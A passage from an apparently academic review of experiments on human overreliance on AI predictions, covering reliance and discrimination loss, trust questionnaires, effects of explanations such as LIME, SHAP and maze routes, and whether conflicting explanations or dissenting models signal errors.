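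Accuracy weights all errors equally, but some may do more harm than others. Over 100 cases with the better model, group B follows about 3 fewer wrong predictions than group A but rejects 14 to 15 more right ones. This trade-off is worthwhile only if following a wrong prediction does at least about four and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A doctor who fears missing a cancer might accept that trade-off, but a content moderator might not.

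A combined score can also hide the opposite change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations in words raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent) than without them (40.0 per cent), and there was no sign that explanations affected how often people followed right advice differently from how often they followed wrong advice. If the model is usually right, this kind of score rises when people follow all advice slightly more often, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

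### Two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of overreliance because following a wrong prediction is not always an error of judgement. If users cannot spot the mistakes of a model that is right 87 per cent of the time, and would do worse alone, their best policy is to follow every prediction. Under the usual definition, their overreliance would be 100 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues similarly point out that if a model's errors are random, people should follow either all its predictions or none, whichever is better on average. People can tell right predictions from wrong ones only if the errors have a recognisable pattern.

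Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that a person adopts the model's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare four scores:

- $R_0$, the baseline, is the score from always using one's own answer or always using the model's, whichever is higher.
- $R$, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible choice between the two answers in each case, given the available information.
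- $R_\gamma$ is the best score possible for someone who adopts the model's answer as often as the real user does.
- $P$ is the real user's score.

The shortfall from the benchmark splits into two parts, both measured against the most that combining person and model could add:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_\gamma}{R-R_0},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_\gamma-P}{R-R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from adopting the model's answer too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from adopting it in the wrong cases.

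In the worked example, people's first answers were right in 55 per cent of the 20 cases and the model's in 60 per cent, so the baseline is 60 per cent. People initially disagreed with the model on 11 cases, and the model was right on 6 of them. If the cases contain enough information to tell who is right whenever the two disagree, an ideal decision-maker would switch to the model's answer in those 6 cases and score 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, missing only the 3 cases where person and model made the same mistake.

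| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the model's answer (ideal: 6) | 8 | 4 |
| Best score with that many switches | 75% | 75% |
| Actual score | 65% | 65% |
| Reliance loss | 10/25 = 40% | 10/25 = 40% |
| Discrimination loss | 10/25 = 40% | 10/25 = 40% |

Group A relies on the model too much, and the warning leads group B to rely on it too little. The two errors are equally harmful, and both groups are equally bad at choosing when to switch.

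Separating how much people rely on a model from when they rely on it can change which remedy an experiment seems to support. Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer law-school admission test questions with a model's help. They suspected that explanations did not improve participants' results because participants relied on the model too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did rely on the model more than an ideal decision-maker would, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following the model on the wrong questions, so making participants more sceptical in general would have achieved little.

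Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In every condition, participants would have scored higher by always following the model. Even ideal choices between the person's answer and the model's would have scored only slightly higher than always following the model. People can add almost nothing in such an experiment, so it is a poor test of whether a particular kind of explanation helps them contribute.

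The method needs people's unaided answers, which a concurrent design doesn't record. The benchmark is also hard to estimate if every case is different, because the researcher can then identify the best choice only from the outcome, which no decision-maker could have known. Guo and colleagues used an overly generous benchmark based on outcomes for their main results and checked their conclusions against a stricter one that groups similar cases.

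### Questionnaires and behaviour

Asking people whether they trust a model is easier than recording their decisions. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments asked about trust, confidence or other perceptions. Such answers are of limited use for predicting reliance.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to imagine that they published fact-checks. Each person saw eight claims with a language model's verdict and stated certainty, and could open two pieces of evidence for each claim. One group also saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation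 made no significant difference.

Participants then rated ten statements about the system from 1 to 5. Their total scores correlated with the share of verdicts they had used ($r=0.425$), so stated trust accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour ($0.425^2$).

Even this moderate correlation may exaggerate the link between attitude and behaviour. Some of the questionnaire's statements concern the system's honesty and competence, but others concern whether people would feel comfortable acting on its information, which is close to reliance itself. Sun (2026) accordingly renames the scale "subjective reliance" in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same study. People also filled in the questionnaire after making their eight decisions, so some may have inferred their trust from those decisions.

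The results are also inconsistent. Both versions of the study report that trust and use of the verdicts correlated negatively within each of the three groups, at −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. The overall correlation could then be positive only if the groups with more trust also used the verdicts far more. But the groups were nearly alike, with average trust ranging from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and average use of the verdicts from 52 to 58 per cent. The positive and negative figures therefore can't describe the same two variables.

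Two of the ten statements are worded negatively and need reverse scoring, but a scoring error would probably weaken the correlation rather than reverse it. The three negative figures are more likely mislabelled. They average −0.29, which is exactly the overall correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and the use of evidence. If the figures belong to that pair of variables, the positive correlation stands. Only a check of the original data could confirm the mislabelling.

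Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, tested trust more strictly, by having people choose whether to delegate decisions without seeing the model's prediction. After five practice cases with SHAP charts, 360 participants either classified each of 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous themselves or delegated the decision to a model that was right on 16 of them. They earned 15 points for a correct decision and lost 10 or 25, depending on their group, for a wrong one.

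Participants delegated only 35 per cent of the decisions. When they decided for themselves, they were wrong 45 per cent of the time, so on average they earned about 4 points a case under the small penalty and lost about 3 under the large one. Delegating every case would have earned them 10 points under the small penalty and 7 under the large one. Yet by the end, most of them said they tended to trust the model.

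Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that stated trust and trust shown in behaviour are fundamentally different. Comparing the levels of the two is weak evidence for this, because a rating on a five-point scale and a share of delegated decisions have no common unit. The link between individuals' answers and their behaviour is more informative. How much people delegated was related to the trust they reported afterwards, but by the study's figures it accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in reported trust that the experimental conditions left unexplained. The 35 per cent figure also isn't an estimate of reliance in ordinary decision support, where people can inspect a prediction before they accept it.

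### Trust calibration

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, define trust calibration as the balance between people's trust in a system and its actual trustworthiness. A simple test is to ask users how often they think the model is right and compare their answer with its real accuracy. The model in the worked example is right 60 per cent of the time, so a user who expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points and trusts it too much.

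A user can be well calibrated in this sense but poor at discrimination, which means telling right predictions from wrong ones. A user who gives each of the 20 predictions a 60 per cent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated on average but can't tell which to follow. Another who gives every right prediction 90 per cent and every wrong one 70 per cent trusts the model too much, yet could separate the two kinds perfectly. To learn whether an explanation helps with individual decisions, researchers therefore have to compare users' ratings of right and wrong predictions as well as measure the average rating.

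Newen and colleagues think it is practically impossible to verify that trust exactly matches trustworthiness, so they test whether people trust better models more than worse ones. They showed 196 people two image classifiers, one with accuracies of 99 and 80 per cent on two sets of data and the other with 95 and 90 per cent. They regard the second as better because the first may have memorised part of its data. People who had also received a visual explanation then compared two models with identical accuracies. One correctly marked badly written digits as uncertain, and the other did the opposite.

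This test measures only whether people rank the models correctly. Someone could trust the better model more and still trust both far too much. The test also concerns the choice of a model, which a system's buyer makes, whereas a loan officer has to judge individual predictions from a model someone else chose.

### Weak points of the experiments

Most experiments use a proxy task, which stands in for the decision that researchers care about. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and 7 simulated the model's advice instead of using a real model. In about 45 per cent, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. A crowd worker has little basis for noticing that an explanation cites a medically implausible symptom, so such experiments may underestimate how well a doctor would tell good explanations from bad ones.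 They could also overestimate how attentive a busy doctor would be.

The wording of the task also matters. Warren and colleagues first asked pilot participants whether each claim was true or false, and found that people often read the evidence and ignored the model. They therefore asked participants to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research, and added a five-minute time limit. After these changes, people paid more attention to the model. But the new question mixes disbelief with caution, because someone who thinks a correct verdict is probably right but wants another source counts as not following it.

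Researchers often include more wrong predictions than the model would normally make, because each one provides information about overreliance. Half the verdicts in the fact-checking study were wrong, while Abbaspour Onari and colleagues matched the proportion of wrong predictions to their model's accuracy. With a realistic error rate of 13 per cent, 20 cases would contain only two or three errors. A larger share of errors gives more precise estimates but makes wariness look more useful than it would be in practice. Recalculating accuracy for the real error rate, as in the worked example, partly corrects this, unless people notice the errors during the experiment and become more cautious.

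Incentives affect how carefully people check. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people overrely less when a correct answer is worth the effort of finding it. Participants in the fact-checking study received £4.50 whatever they decided and lost nothing by choosing more research. A working journalist would lose time, so participants may have chosen it more readily than a journalist would. A bonus for correct answers encourages effort, but it reproduces the real trade-off only if it penalises the two kinds of error in proportion to the harm they do.

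Finally, many studies are too small to detect modest effects on overreliance, because it can be measured only when the model's prediction is wrong. The experiments in the review had about 309 participants on average, often divided among several conditions. In the fact-checking study, each group had about 70 people who each saw four wrong verdicts, which gives roughly 280 decisions per group. Even if those decisions were independent, the study would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points between two groups. The largest observed difference in overreliance was 7 points, between 32 and 39 per cent, so the lack of a significant effect does not rule out one of practical importance.

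Detecting a difference of 5 points would take over 1,400 relevant decisions per group, or about 360 people with four wrong verdicts each. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, which raises the number needed even further. Adding participants also can't make up for a small set of cases. All 208 people saw the same four wrong verdicts, and the result might have been different if the errors had been easier or harder to spot.

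## What a single explanation does to reliance

Suppose people follow 50 per cent of a model's wrong predictions when they see no explanation, 60 per cent when they see one, and 50 per cent when they see two that conflict. The conflicting explanations reduce overreliance by 10 percentage points compared with one explanation, but leave it unchanged compared with none. To judge whether conflict helps, a researcher therefore needs to know how a single explanation affects reliance, and experiments on that question have produced opposite results.

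### Following right and wrong predictions alike

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, do the same for book reviews, and answer law-school admission questions. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone, 84 per cent for the reviews and 65 per cent for the law questions. In the eight earlier studies they list, as in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the model was better than the people it was helping, so people could become more accurate just by following it more often.

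Each condition had about 100 people. Some participants saw the model's prediction and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the prediction. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the law questions, so one of the researchers wrote up to two sentences in support of each possible answer. On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time on their own, 89 per cent with the prediction and confidence, and 88 per cent when LIME's highlights were added. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks either.

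These averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When a model is right 84 per cent of the time, a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of right predictions people follow cancels out a rise of more than 10 points in overreliance.

The content of the explanations may account for both effects. The explanation for a wrong answer to a law question matched the one for the right answer in tone and length, so a reader could not tell from the style that the answer was wrong. In the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that favoured the prediction, whether or not it was right. Replacing LIME's words with phrases chosen by a person did not help significantly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that making explanations as convincing as possible may be the wrong goal.

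### Explanations that let people check the answer

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reached a different result with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

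The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. The table shows how much higher overreliance was without the route than with it:

| Maze | Estimated difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The estimates appear to be log-odds. If so, the odds of following a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were almost six times as high without the route. The route also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes, which greater wariness alone would not explain.

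The evidence that the route made no difference in easy and medium mazes is weaker. The interval for medium mazes includes effects as large as the one for hard mazes. People also made few mistakes in easy mazes to begin with, so there was probably little overreliance to reduce.

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute their results to participants weighing effort against reward. A participant can solve the maze, check the AI's route or accept it unchecked. Solving a hard maze takes a lot of effort and following a highlighted line takes little, so checking becomes attractive. When they replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", overreliance was no lower than without an explanation. Overreliance fell when they raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents.

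In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. However, software that can colour the illegal part of a route has already detected the error, so a person hardly needs to check for it.

An explanation seems to reduce overreliance if it contains evidence about the answer itself and checking that evidence is much easier than doing the task. When an AI picks the exit to a maze and draws a route to it, the user can easily check whether the route is unbroken, which proves the exit is right, or crosses a wall, which shows that the AI has not justified its answer. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the model, but the user still has to read the review to learn whether it is positive. An argument about a law question concerns the answer, but judging it may take as much effort as answering the question.

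The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. Bansal and colleagues showed participants the model's confidence and told them after each case whether they had been right, while participants in the maze experiments received neither during the main phase. The comparison between highlighted and written routes is better evidence because it changed only how easily people could check the same information, but it did not include explanations that contain no evidence about the answer.

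Most feature attributions are like this. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP gives only a rough understanding of a model and does not necessarily show whether a prediction is true. For example, a SHAP chart can show a loan officer that a bankruptcy counted towards refusal, but not whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

### How people come to reject a prediction

When people cannot verify a prediction, they judge it against what they already believe. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they used a model's predictions. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone decided 16 cases alone, then again with the model's help. They saw a LIME explanation for eight cases and,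 for the other eight, the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

Some participants rejected a prediction because they had a strong opinion of their own, which people can do without seeing an explanation. One was sure that truck drivers who haul private goods earn well, and ignored the model's prediction.

Others rejected a prediction because they disagreed with how the model weighed the features. One participant noticed that the model had picked up "university" but not "adjunct" in a biography of an "adjunct clinical lecturer", and took this as a sign that the prediction "professor" was wrong. Such a judgement helps only if the user is right about how the features should be weighed.

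Participants also looked for signs that the model couldn't handle a case reliably. The similar cases could provide such signs, for example when the model had predicted one of them wrongly. In an exploratory analysis, LIME explanations increased overreliance and did not make people more accurate than they had been alone. Similar cases reduced overreliance, and people who saw them did better than people alone or the model alone.

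Chen and colleagues suggest that the highlights interfered with people's own judgement. One participant admitted to scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. People without a firm opinion searched the explanation for a reason to doubt the model, and tended to follow its prediction if they found none. A few made sense of a surprising explanation. For example, when the model predicted "professor" but highlighted medical words, one participant decided the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction.

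What participants said while thinking aloud is better evidence here than the difference in overreliance, because each participant saw only three wrong predictions with each type of explanation, for a total of 78 decisions per type. Forty-two per cent of the participants considered themselves experts in machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made all of them study the explanations more closely than usual.

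### When a good explanation accompanies a wrong prediction

Disagreeing with an explanation is a useful reason to reject a prediction only if explanations tend to look worse when predictions are wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when they don't, using 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays with a model that was right 70 per cent of the time. For 20 images they saw only the model's suggested finding. For the rest they also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the model, a written explanation, or both, with 20 images for each. Three radiologists had rated the explanations for clinical accuracy, separately from whether the suggestion was right. This produced four combinations, for which Kayser and colleagues give these examples:

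| Explanation | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate | Pneumonia: participants were convinced and usually correct | Alveolar haemorrhage: participants were misled into agreeing |
| Mostly inaccurate | Aspiration: participants were confused and did worse than without an explanation | Atelectasis: participants noticed the error more often |

Explanations therefore helped when their accuracy matched that of the suggestion and otherwise did harm. Developers who make explanations more clinically accurate without improving the model may make the model's errors more persuasive.

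Written explanations significantly increased overreliance, but less so when paired with a heat map. The combination was the most useful of the three types of explanation. The heat map may have made the text easier to check by showing doctors where to look. That would fit the maze results, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Examples and intervals

An experiment on mushroom picking supports the use of similar cases. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) compares heat maps, similar images from the training data, and concepts the network detected in the image. Similar images improved people's decisions the most. According to the summary in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, heat maps had no significant effect, and similar images helped only when the model's advice was wrong.

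But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* also reports a new experiment that found no such advantage. Its 274 participants received either advice alone or advice with a feature-based explanation, an example-based explanation or both. No type of explanation improved any form of reliance. People who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

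"Example-based" explanations differ considerably in content, which could account for some of this conflict. An example with its true answer can show that the model makes mistakes on similar cases, whereas a typical member of the predicted class can't, and may just make the prediction look reasonable. It is also unclear whether the benefit that Chen and colleagues observed depended on people having to think aloud.

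Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation in a study of house prices with 236 participants. A point counterfactual gives a single set of values that would change the prediction, such as a specific floor area, while an interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature. Of two other groups, one saw feature importance scores and the other saw no explanation.

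At the end of the study, participants chose for each house whether to let the model estimate the price or estimate it themselves. Only the group with interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. When the researchers hid three of each house's ten features, this difference disappeared, and all groups chose the model more than half the time.

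One possible reason is that people who lack information have cause to delegate the decision whatever explanation they have seen. This part of the study, like the mushroom experiment by Abbaspour Onari and colleagues, measured delegation, so it doesn't show whether people followed fewer wrong predictions. More delegation probably helped here, because people tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves.

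In the part of Röber and colleagues' study where participants estimated prices with the model's help, interval counterfactuals reduced their errors significantly compared with no explanation. Point counterfactuals came close to doing so ($p=0.079$), and the differences between types of explanation were not significant. Röber and colleagues describe interval counterfactuals as clearly superior to the other types, but the evidence for that is weaker than their description suggests.

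### How much attention people pay

Explanations can't help people who barely look at them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from a sequential experiment in which 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. Each group saw either no explanation or feature importance shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the plainly wrong option, and 87 per cent of participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. That figure exaggerates how little people read in general, because the instruction was in the easiest case of the set, where the model agreed with everyone's first answer and people had little reason to read on.

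People seem to read explanations selectively. They took about 46 per cent less time over their final answer when the model agreed with their first one. This saves effort, but a user who has made the same mistake as the model is especially unlikely to notice anything wrong in the explanation.

Accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before people saw the suggestion to 72.3 per cent afterwards. The model was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73 per cent, so people could have improved this much by following it without reading the explanation. People were less accurate when they took more than 20 seconds over the final answer (66.8 per cent) than when they took less than two seconds (75.1 per cent), probably because difficult cases took longer.

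Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom think through each prediction and its explanation, and instead develop general rules about when to follow a model. One remedy is to force people to engage, for instance by making them wait before they see the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, such measures reduced overreliance but also made people follow fewer correct predictions. A conflict between explanations might slow people down in much the same way, and also lead them to follow fewer correct predictions.

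### What carries over from one task to another

Across tasks, people who see a model's prediction seldom become more accurate when they also see an explanation. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, cite a review that searched hundreds of studies and found only nine with a suitable design. Together, the nine showed no significant effect of adding explanations to a model's help. In their own experiment, 136 people answered questions about short texts with various explanations or none, and the type of explanation did not significantly affect their performance.

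The effect on overreliance is less consistent. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not reduce overreliance in a game or a simulated radiology task, and sometimes increased it. Schemmer and colleagues found that feature-based explanations helped people switch to correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted incorrect advice. The clearest exception among these experiments is the hard mazes, where the explanation came close to proving the answer.

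People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect. In a task using beer reviews, 53 per cent of people who saw explanations written by a person found them useful, compared with 38 per cent of those who saw automatically generated explanations in the same format, but the first group made no better decisions. In the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, explanations based on Integrated Gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, yet the people who saw them scored highest. People who trusted the model less generally did better, but the model was wrong half the time, which favours people who distrust it.

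The results also depend on which mistakes the model makes. Bansal and colleagues used the same type of model, the same explanation method and the same accuracy for beer and book reviews. Compared with showing confidence alone, adding LIME's highlights made people less accurate when the model was wrong about a beer review, but about 5 per cent more accurate when it was wrong about a book review. People working alone got most of the book reviews that the model misjudged right, so participants may have seen it fail on easy cases and learned to be careful. Each set had only eight wrong predictions, and a different eight might have reversed either result. An experiment on conflicting explanations therefore needs its own groups that see one explanation and no explanation, with every group judging the same cases.

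## What a conflict can tell the user

The case for showing users conflicting explanations of one prediction depends on four premises:

1. An explanation shown alone makes a wrong prediction look justified.
2. Seeing a conflict lowers the user's confidence in the prediction.
3. A conflict lowers confidence more when the prediction is wrong.
4. A user who doubts the prediction has a better way to decide.

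If a conflict between explanations lowers users' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, it only makes them warier, and warier users make less accurate decisions when the model is usually right.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

Whether an explanation makes errors more convincing depends on the task. LIME's highlights made people less accurate when the model was wrong about a beer review, while routes drawn on hard mazes helped people reject wrong suggestions. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports that when the model was wrong, participants' confidence in its output tended to rise with the amount of explanation, and they were more willing to accept the prediction. When the model was right, they were fairly confident however much explanation they saw.

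This is a tendency rather than a firm effect, but it raises a problem for the proposed remedy. A second attribution gives users more explanation, even if it conflicts with the first. Users who respond to the amount of explanation and barely read the content could become more confident in a wrong prediction.

### Two conflicting attributions of one prediction

Apparently, no controlled experiment has given decision makers conflicting attributions of one prediction from two methods and measured whether they followed the prediction. Bove and colleagues claim that such conflicts lower trust, and support this partly with work by Krishna and colleagues. But Krishna and colleagues told participants in their online study to assume that the prediction was right, so the answers can't show whether a conflict makes people doubt a prediction.

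*XALIGN* comes closest to providing direct evidence. Two visualisation experts and a meteorological data expert each used its side-by-side display of three attribution methods in a single session while thinking aloud. All three agreed that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but two were unsure whether they understood why the model had made its prediction.

The evaluation had no comparison group and did not record whether anyone followed a prediction. After an introduction using the German Credit dataset, the experts worked on weather data, on which the three attribution methods agreed very well. Their ratings therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a conflict between those methods.

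Other experiments have compared explanation methods without making a conflict visible. In *OpenHEXAI* (2024), people generally reported more trust with LIME than with SHAP, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. LIME also made their decisions less fair by the study's objective measures, although their own answers suggested otherwise. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested how well people understood LIME and SHAP and could predict the model's behaviour, not whether they would follow the model. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, some people saw two explanations together, one based on features and one on examples, but the pairs were not chosen to conflict.

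There is also little evidence about the opposite approach, removing the conflict before users see it. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) notes that researchers had not yet run user tests of the explanations produced by Schwarzschild and colleagues' consensus training.

### Unstable, unfaithful and implausible explanations

*Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, reports no significant difference in users' stated trust between stable and unstable explanations, though one might expect instability to lower confidence if conflict does. The study asked 30 people to predict students' performance levels with the help of explanations. In one part, the researchers made two small changes to a student's data and showed an updated LIME explanation each time.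 The explanation stayed nearly the same in one version and fluctuated considerably in the other.

Wang and colleagues also report that "behaviour-based trust" was higher with the stable explanations. They define this trust as the share of appropriate decisions, so the result suggests that people decided better, not that they relied on the model more. Stated trust did not depend significantly on whether the explanations matched the model's actual feature importance or on whether they came from LIME or SHAP, but a sample of 30 could easily miss a moderate effect. The comparison between LIME and SHAP is especially weak because the researchers edited both methods' explanations to reach the desired accuracy.

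Experts may resolve a conflict by believing the explanation that fits what they know. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to rate imaginary image classifiers on a five-point scale from rejecting the model to recommending it. They told participants that every model was 97 per cent accurate. Each model came with a heat map that marked either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image, and a very high or very low score for the map's faithfulness.

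The table shows the average differences for chest X-rays among the 17 doctors who had classified all four images correctly themselves:

| Comparison | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Relevant or irrelevant area, faithful map | 1.81 |
| Relevant or irrelevant area, unfaithful map | 1.11 |
| Faithful or unfaithful map, relevant area | 0.82 |
| Faithful or unfaithful map, irrelevant area | 0.11 |

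Only the two differences for relevance were statistically significant. The figures imply that doctors rated a model with a plausible but unfaithful map about one point higher than a model with a faithful but implausible one. If they judge two maps of the same prediction similarly, a conflict may not lower their confidence much, because they can accept the plausible map and dismiss the other. This is conjecture, because nobody in the study saw two explanations of one prediction.

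Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness instead. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and neither of the two X-ray comparisons was. Participants also had an explicit faithfulness score, which a loan officer comparing SHAP and LIME charts would not have.

A conflict between methods may also worry users less than it worries researchers, because both explanations accompany the same prediction. A loan officer who sees two charts under the word "refuse" could take them as two reasons for the same answer. Confidence does seem to fall when the answers conflict too. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) found that trust was lowest among people who also saw a second model's opposite prediction and the explanation for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues similarly found that inconsistencies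 in a language model's explanations made people rely less on its wrong answers.

### The chance of error after a conflict

A conflict can help users tell right predictions from wrong ones only if it occurs more often when the prediction is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the chance of an error once a conflict has appeared:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{conflict})=\frac{P(\text{conflict}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{conflict}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})+P(\text{conflict}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}$$

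Suppose a model errs on 13 per cent of cases, and two explanation methods conflict on 60 per cent of its wrong predictions and 50 per cent of its right ones. For 1,000 predictions, the numbers are:

| | Wrong predictions | Right predictions | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods conflict | 78 | 435 | 15% |
| Methods agree | 52 | 435 | 11% |
| All | 130 | 870 | 13% |

A conflict raises the chance of error by only two percentage points. A user who rejected every prediction with a conflict would reject 435 correct predictions to catch 78 wrong ones.

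Frequent conflicts can never be very informative. The wrong predictions with a conflict can't outnumber all the wrong predictions, so

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{conflict})\le\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{conflict})}$$

If this model's explanations conflict on half of all predictions, a conflict can raise the chance of error from 13 per cent to at most 26 per cent, even if every wrong prediction has one. For a prediction with a conflict to be more likely wrong than right, conflicts would have to be almost seven times as common on wrong predictions as on right ones ($0.87/0.13\approx6.7$).

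How informative a conflict is depends on how conflict is defined. If any difference in the top five features counts, conflicts may be too common to carry much information. Opposite signs for the most important feature would presumably be rarer and might be more informative.

### A second model's opposite prediction

A conflict between two models' predictions is much stronger evidence of error. Reingold and colleagues used a first model that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive and was wrong on 38 of about 320 test reviews. They then trained a small neural network on the same data, with a setting $\lambda$ that determined how strongly training pushed it to disagree with the first model. With $\lambda=0$ there was no such push. The second model still disagreed on 8.66 per cent of the reviews, or about 28, and corrected 40.1 per cent of the first model's errors, or about 15.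 These averages over five training runs give the following rounded numbers:

| | First model wrong | First model right | Chance that the first model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model disagrees | 15 | 12 | 55% |
| Second model agrees | 23 | 270 | 8% |
| All | 38 | 282 | 12% |

A dissent thus raises the chance of error from 12 to 55 per cent. The result is close to half for a simple reason. With two possible answers, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so two equally accurate models must each be wrong in half of those cases. In general, if the models' error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and they disagree on a share $\delta$ of cases, then

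$$P(\text{first wrong}\mid\text{disagree})=\frac12+\frac{e_1-e_2}{2\delta}$$

When the two models disagreed here, the first was wrong more than half the time because the second was slightly more accurate. In other runs without a push to disagree, Reingold and colleagues trained the second model on larger batches of reviews, and it was less accurate than the first. It disagreed about as often but corrected only 28.4 per cent of the first model's errors. When it disagreed, the first model was therefore wrong about 39 per cent of the time, which is still more than three times its overall error rate.

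Nothing comparable follows when two methods explain one model, because both may be faithful and the prediction may still be right.

A dissent also loses its value as a warning if developers can produce one for almost any case. Reingold and colleagues describe doing this by adding the case to the training data with the opposite label. With 320 training reviews, this method produced an opposing prediction for 91 per cent of cases, and the retrained model was still 84 per cent accurate. By the limit above, knowing only that such a dissent exists could raise the estimated chance of error from 12 to at most 13 per cent. The opposing explanation might still contain a good reason to reject the prediction, but the user would have to recognise it.

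### Whether conflicts accompany errors

Explanation methods may conflict more often when a model is wrong. *XALIGN* suggests that conflicts can arise where the model has little data or its behaviour is locally unstable, and models may well make more mistakes there. But it also lists non-linear boundaries and interactions between features as possible causes, and a model may need these to predict correctly. In the earlier machine example, the methods disagree about age and temperature even if the risk score is correct.

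No study appears to have directly measured whether two explanation methods conflict more often on a model's wrong predictions. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues, who proposed this link, compared the methods only on correct predictions.

Two studies show that individual explanations change when the model is wrong. *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) scores heat maps by how well the areas they mark predict a change in the model's classification. Scores were lower for 5,000 misclassified images than for 5,000 correctly classified ones, but the methods ranked in the same order. The methods may therefore all get worse when the model is wrong, without conflicting more with each other.

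*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) had 400 crowd workers assess explanations of misclassified texts, using 100 texts from each dataset. The highlighted words were ambiguous more often than those in explanations of correctly classified texts. A careful reader might notice this ambiguity without seeing a second method's explanation.

Thackshanaramana and Brunet and colleagues found that explanations often differ between models that make the same prediction. Those conflicts are between models, so they don't rule out a link between error and conflict among explanation methods, but they give little reason to assume one.

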